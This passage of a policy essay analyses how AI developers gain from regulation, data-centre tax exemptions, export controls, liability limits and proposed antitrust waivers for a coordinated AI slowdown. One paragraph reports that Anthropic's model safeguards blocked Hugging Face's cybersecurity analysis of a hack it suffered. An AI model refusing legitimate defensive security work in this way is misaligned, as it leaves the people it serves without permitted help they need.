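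The other main defence is that the exemptions pay for themselves. Virginia's report estimates that investments from fiscal 2024 and 2025 will produce $5.35 billion in state and local taxes over five years, compared with $3.23 billion forgone, or about $1.65 for every dollar forgone. But about two-thirds of that revenue would go to cities and counties, leaving the state government with 53 cents per dollar forgone. This is close to the 48 cents that JLARC calculated separately, according to Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm that lobbies for data centres.

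Whether the exemption really pays for itself depends on how many of the data centres would have come to Virginia anyway. Call the share that would have come *s*. Without the exemption, Virginia would collect that share of the $5.35 billion, and also that share of the $3.23 billion it now gives up. The exemption therefore makes a profit only if

5.35 − 3.23 > *s* × (5.35 + 3.23)

which means that *s* has to be below about 25%. In other words, the exemption must have attracted at least three-quarters of the investment. Virginia's officials assume 90%, based on a JLARC review from 2019. The table shows what happens to their result under other estimates.

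| Share of investment the exemption attracted | Basis | Result for state and local budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Virginia's assumption | $1.3bn gain |
| 30% | Georgia's latest estimate | $3.9bn loss |
| 25% | Top of Timothy Bartik's range for business incentives | $4.3bn loss |

The 30% figure comes from the University of Georgia's Carl Vinson Institute, whose work the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) summarises. The institute had put the share at 90% in 2022, according to TIME's *Why Tax Breaks for Data Centers Could Backfire on States*, so even a competent team's estimates can change greatly within a few years. Its later report attributes only $41.5 million of state revenue in fiscal 2025 to the exemption, which cost $474.2 million. That is about nine cents of revenue per dollar of cost, although the auditor's summary gives a return of 4%.

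The economist Bartik estimated in 2018 that business incentives change between 2% and 25% of firms' decisions about where to locate. Data centres may respond more strongly than other businesses because they buy so much taxable equipment and can serve customers from far away. But Northern Virginia has an unusually good fibre-optic network and many customers nearby, which a company can't get by moving to a state with lower taxes.

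Local governments have a stronger case for welcoming data centres. JLARC found that data centres provided from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue in the five Virginia localities with relatively mature data-centre markets. In Texas, the consulting firm TXP estimated that they would generate $5.1 billion a year by 2028, according to HPPR's *Study* (2026). Texans for Economic Liberty commissioned the study to show legislators the benefits of data centres. TXP estimated the data centres' value from their expected electricity use because no central record exists. Its total also includes taxes from data centres that would have come without any discount, so it can't show that the discounts were worthwhile.

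A tax exemption that pays for itself in one state can still lose money for the country. If an exemption leads Amazon to build in Virginia instead of Ohio, Virginia gains revenue that Ohio would have received. Most states that compete with Virginia for data centres offer similar exemptions, so each would fear losing business if it stopped alone. If they all stopped, companies would probably still build most of their data centres in the United States and pay the tax.

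## How burdens and subsidies compare, and the policies that are neither

A subsidy is worth roughly what it saves a developer. The comparable figure for a rule is the profit it diverts from rivals to the developer, minus the developer's compliance costs, so those costs alone don't determine the rule's value. Nobody has measured the diverted profit for any AI law.

A rough calculation shows how much this missing figure matters. If a developer the size of Anthropic keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, the $10 million compliance programme from the earlier illustration pays for itself by bringing in $50 million of sales that rivals would otherwise have made. That is about 0.07% of Anthropic's revenue at its late-2026 rate. The rule would have to divert $950 million of sales, or 1.4% of revenue, to be worth as much after compliance costs as the $180 million tax saving in the example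 of rented computing. Either shift would be hard to detect in a market that grows this fast. So we can't conclude that developers gain more from subsidies just because subsidies run to billions of dollars and the paperwork for a safety law costs thousands.

### The same questions for both

The table applies the same questions to rules and subsidies. "Measured" here includes facts that public records show directly.

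| Question | Safety rules | Subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly value to leading developers | Unknown | Estimated: $0.9bn–$3.7bn for all developers together, from four states' tax exemptions |
| Yearly cost to a leading developer | Estimated: about $40,000–$815,000 for paperwork. Unknown for testing and delay | Unknown: some deals require jobs and investment |
| Effect on rivals | Unknown | Unknown |
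| Who pays | Unknown: some mix of developers, investors and customers | Estimated: taxpayers in four states, about $7.3bn a year |
| Visibility to voters | Measured: the laws are public. Unknown: any effect on prices | Measured: 14 states with exemptions don't publish the full yearly cost |
| How long it lasts | Measured: Biden's reporting duty lasted less than 15 months. SB 53 has no end date | Measured: Virginia's exemption dates from 2010. Meta's tax waiver in El Paso runs for 35 years |
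| Need for a safety argument | Measured: supporters of the main laws relied on one | Measured: none of the ten arguments examined earlier used one |

A data centre tax exemption can continue for decades without a new vote, which doesn't fit well with the theory that companies prefer rules because rules outlast subsidies. Virginia's exemption survived an attempt to end it early, whereas a new president cancelled Biden's reporting duty with one signature. A developer that wants lasting help should care more about whether it comes in a statute, a contract or an executive order than about whether it is a rule or a subsidy.

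Several important policies are neither burdens on the developer that asks for them nor subsidies to it. Some burden other companies instead. Others release the developer from a law that already binds it or might soon.

### Chip export controls

Export controls limit the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Anthropic wants stricter controls. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, a ChinaTalk interview from early 2025, Amodei compared powerful AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that would bring economic, scientific and military power. He also said that DeepSeek was perhaps joining the few companies able to train frontier models. His reason for the controls was national security, but DeepSeek, the Chinese company that worried him, was also a new competitor.

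On 30 November 2026 Amodei endorsed three export-control bills in a sequel to his September essay, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) and The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describe what they would do:

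- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking for advanced chips, to make smuggling harder.
- The AI Overwatch Act would treat chip sales more like arms sales and let Congress block licences for countries such as China.
- The Match Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

Nvidia has fought such measures, with some success. In 2025 it led a lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, that got the Gain AI Act removed from the annual defence bill. The act would have let American companies buy AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. Weeks later, the administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue. Representative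 Gregory Meeks has pointed out that Nvidia's reported $25 million gift towards a White House ballroom came months before that approval, though the timing doesn't prove the gift influenced it.

In September 2026 Nvidia and its competitor AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the new provisions (Mills 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). They had less success this time. On 1 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of its chips had reached China. Two days later, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to put all three bills into the defence bill, which Congress still has to pass.

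Export controls help American developers because their Chinese competitors have less computing power and because chips that Nvidia can't sell to China may go to American buyers instead. The controls hurt Chinese developers and suppliers that sell to China. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October, and ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. Huang argues that the controls also help Huawei by giving the Chinese chipmaker a protected home market.

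The American Conservative sees Amodei's support for export controls as a way to undercut a competitor in the name of geopolitics. But Amodei connects the controls to safety, arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Someone who believed that would want export controls whether or not they helped Anthropic. Anthropic also did not get its way in 2025, and scrutiny of Nvidia probably did more than Anthropic's lobbying to change the politics in 2026. The defeat of the Gain AI Act is better evidence of a chip supplier's influence than of a model developer's.

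### Restrictions on Chinese models

OpenAI came closer to asking for a ban on its competitors. In its March 2025 submission for the White House's AI Action Plan, it described DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled. It proposed that the countries with the freest access to American chips ban Chinese equipment and models that threatened privacy or security. After press reports that it wanted to ban DeepSeek, OpenAI said that it did not want to stop people from using such models, and that its aim was to let more countries buy American computing power if their data centres avoided risky Chinese technology.

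OpenAI gave mainly security reasons, such as the theft of data and intellectual property and the Chinese government's power over Chinese companies. These concerns don't depend on AI being able to cause a catastrophe. A broad ban would still have helped OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because Chinese open-weight models are the main low-cost substitutes for theirs. It would have hurt the businesses that had built products on those models.

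According to The American Conservative, Hugging Face could not use Anthropic's models to analyse the hack it suffered, because their safeguards blocked much work on cybersecurity. It used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. A ban on such models would also have taken away a tool that Hugging Face needed. But a model without those safeguards is just as available to attackers, so a government could have a genuine safety reason to restrict it.

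### Regulatory relief

Regulatory relief is a third way developers can benefit from policy, alongside burdensome rules and subsidies. It is worth whatever the avoided rule would have cost the developer. Relief from paperwork is worth little because paperwork is cheap, but relief from a large court judgment or months of waiting for approval could be worth billions. Relief also benefits rivals that the rule would have covered, so a developer can want it without hoping to hurt anyone.

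Relief from regulation is also harder for voters to notice than a new law or a tax break. When a bill dies in committee, no agency has to report how its failure harmed the public. The harm falls on the people the bill would have protected, and most of them will never know about it. Advocates of relief usually justify it by citing innovation and competition with China, as in the campaigns to preempt state laws.

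The self-regulation accord that six companies signed at the White House in September could turn out to be relief if it leads Congress not to pass a binding law. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter, points out that the 308-word accord names no auditors, sets no deadlines and provides no penalties. The accord also calls for less than some of the signatories had publicly demanded that month.

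AI Central's second charge is that a law based on the accord would favour the signatories because they already have the safety teams and board committees the accord describes. The two charges depend on Congress doing different things. If Congress copied the accord as it stands, the law would be too vague to cost a smaller developer much. It could become an entry barrier only if Congress added specific duties and applied them to smaller companies.

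Some critics think developers pursue all of these benefits together. Amba Kak, for example, thinks their lobbying aims both to deter rules and to win government support. This mixture is unsurprising given how many policy areas AI touches. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, quoted by PYMNTS, says no single playbook covers AI, which he compares to semiconductors for export controls, telecoms or power for infrastructure, defence for government purchasing and social media for liability.

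Defenders of the industry reply that its influence makes rules better. Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI, the group that campaigns for a single federal law. He told Chalfant it was a "dangerous fantasy" to think that government could regulate AI without working closely with the people who build it. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project agrees that government should collect as much information from companies as it can, but thinks companies should not write the rules that govern them. Vivek Chilukuri also wants rules to draw on the industry's knowledge, but thinks campaign finance and the revolving door have damaged the trust this requires.

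Leamer and Hauser therefore disagree more about who should write the rules than about information. A developer's knowledge of its models is a good reason to ask it which tests detect a dangerous capability, but not to let it decide how large the fines should be or whether an injured customer can sue.

### Limits on liability

A limit on liability relieves AI developers at the expense of accident victims. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. If the courts would make it pay in full, complete immunity is worth about $100 million a year to it. A smaller developer with the same risk but only $1 billion in assets could pay at most $1 billion before going bankrupt, so immunity is worth at most $10 million a year to it. A liability limit that applies equally to every company can therefore benefit the richest companies most.

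Governments can attach safety conditions to a limit on developers' liability. OpenAI, for example, wanted legal protection in return for cooperating with CAISI. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, offered developers immunity from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their products, such as a doctor's use of a diagnostic tool, if the developers published technical information about their models. The public gains from such an exchange only if the testing or disclosure prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have.

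The Townhall column that Claude largely wrote suggests, as Sacks does, that Amodei wants to escape product liability. It notes that his September essay did not mention the subject, and that liability, unlike an audit fee, grows with the harm a product does.

Amodei addressed the omission in his November essay, writing that AI regulation should not weaken existing liability law and that a company that had failed to take reasonable care should have to pay even if it had complied with the regulations. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) includes this in its summary of his proposals for legislation. He also asked Congress to let states pass stricter laws in most areas, which went further than the draft bill Anthropic had circulated in October. Sacks's accusation about liability no longer applies to Anthropic, unless the company asks for something different in private.

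### Antitrust waivers for a joint slowdown

Amodei wanted common limits for companies in democratic countries. These could cover the computing power used in training, the design of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government mediation or waivers of antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. Sacks replied that the companies should stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel".

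An agreement among AI developers to pause could be illegal. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal without asking why they made it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that a good motive may not help even if a court does consider the reasons. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. Felstead also finds that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also prove an illegal agreement. Most of the problem would disappear if Congress ordered developers to stop when their models reached certain capabilities, because they would be obeying a law rather than conspiring with each other.

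Sacks had told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He thought this would also be good business, because customers want reliable products and a damaging cyberattack would expose the companies to huge lawsuits. But he wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the two companies "to agree not to build it", and antitrust law might forbid such an agreement. Without one, each company has to trust the other not to race ahead. Anthropic had argued earlier in 2026, before the Hugging Face hack, that a pause by one company would only change which company was in front.

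Several groups have asked for a joint slowdown, all citing safety. OpenAI researchers were among those who signed a "Pacing the Frontier" petition in July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei called for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption to permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

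Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI had no intention of waiting for an exemption. The next day, Chris Lehane said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the consumers suing the companies over the slowdown treat this sequence as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. Their complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

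Officials and antitrust experts mostly oppose an exemption from antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said that legitimate collaboration on safety is already legal. Both remarks apply better to sharing information about security flaws than to agreeing on how fast to improve products.

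The antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly rejected a special exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures. Some smaller technology companies also fear that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

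### Who would gain from slowing down

The American Conservative makes the fullest case that a slowdown would be a cartel. Developers lose money because each has to keep spending on new models to stay ahead of the others. If they slowed down together, they could spend less without fear of being overtaken. The magazine compares Amodei's proposed checks on compliance to the published rates of nineteenth-century railway cartels, which let members catch anyone who secretly cut prices. Outside evaluators, whatever their purpose, could do the same for a slowdown by making it harder for a company to hide that it had trained too large a model.

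This reasoning assumes that nobody outside the agreement can catch up. Suppose the leaders are three months ahead and develop at half speed for six months while everyone else continues as before. The leaders make three months' progress and the followers make six, so the lead is gone. The leaders would save on training but would then have to compete with cheaper models of the same quality. A slowdown that binds only the leaders therefore hurts them most, as Amodei argued in August.

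His later proposals would give followers less chance to catch up. The principles he published in November would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News. A developer three months behind would probably count as near. Under one principle, a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. Another would let the authorities block a model's training or release if its safeguards did not match its capabilities.

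There is a good safety reason for a slowdown to cover followers as well as leaders, since a model three months behind the best one may be nearly as dangerous. Covering followers also protects the leaders' commercial position. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls this a classic case of raising rivals' costs, though a sincere company would also want its competitors covered.

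Another article in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), suggests judging the parts of the September plan separately. Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators was credible because the company gave up money, confidentiality and freedom to manage. The requests for common standards and an international agreement were different because they would also bind its competitors.

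By that measure, Anthropic's actions in November also count in its favour. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work. It also began testing a 14-day wait before using its most advanced new models for research meant to improve their successors. None of this needed an antitrust waiver, and it is close to what Sacks had told the company to do. Six weeks is nearly half of the 93-day lead closed models had over the best open-weight model in December, although Anthropic's smaller research projects continued during the delay.
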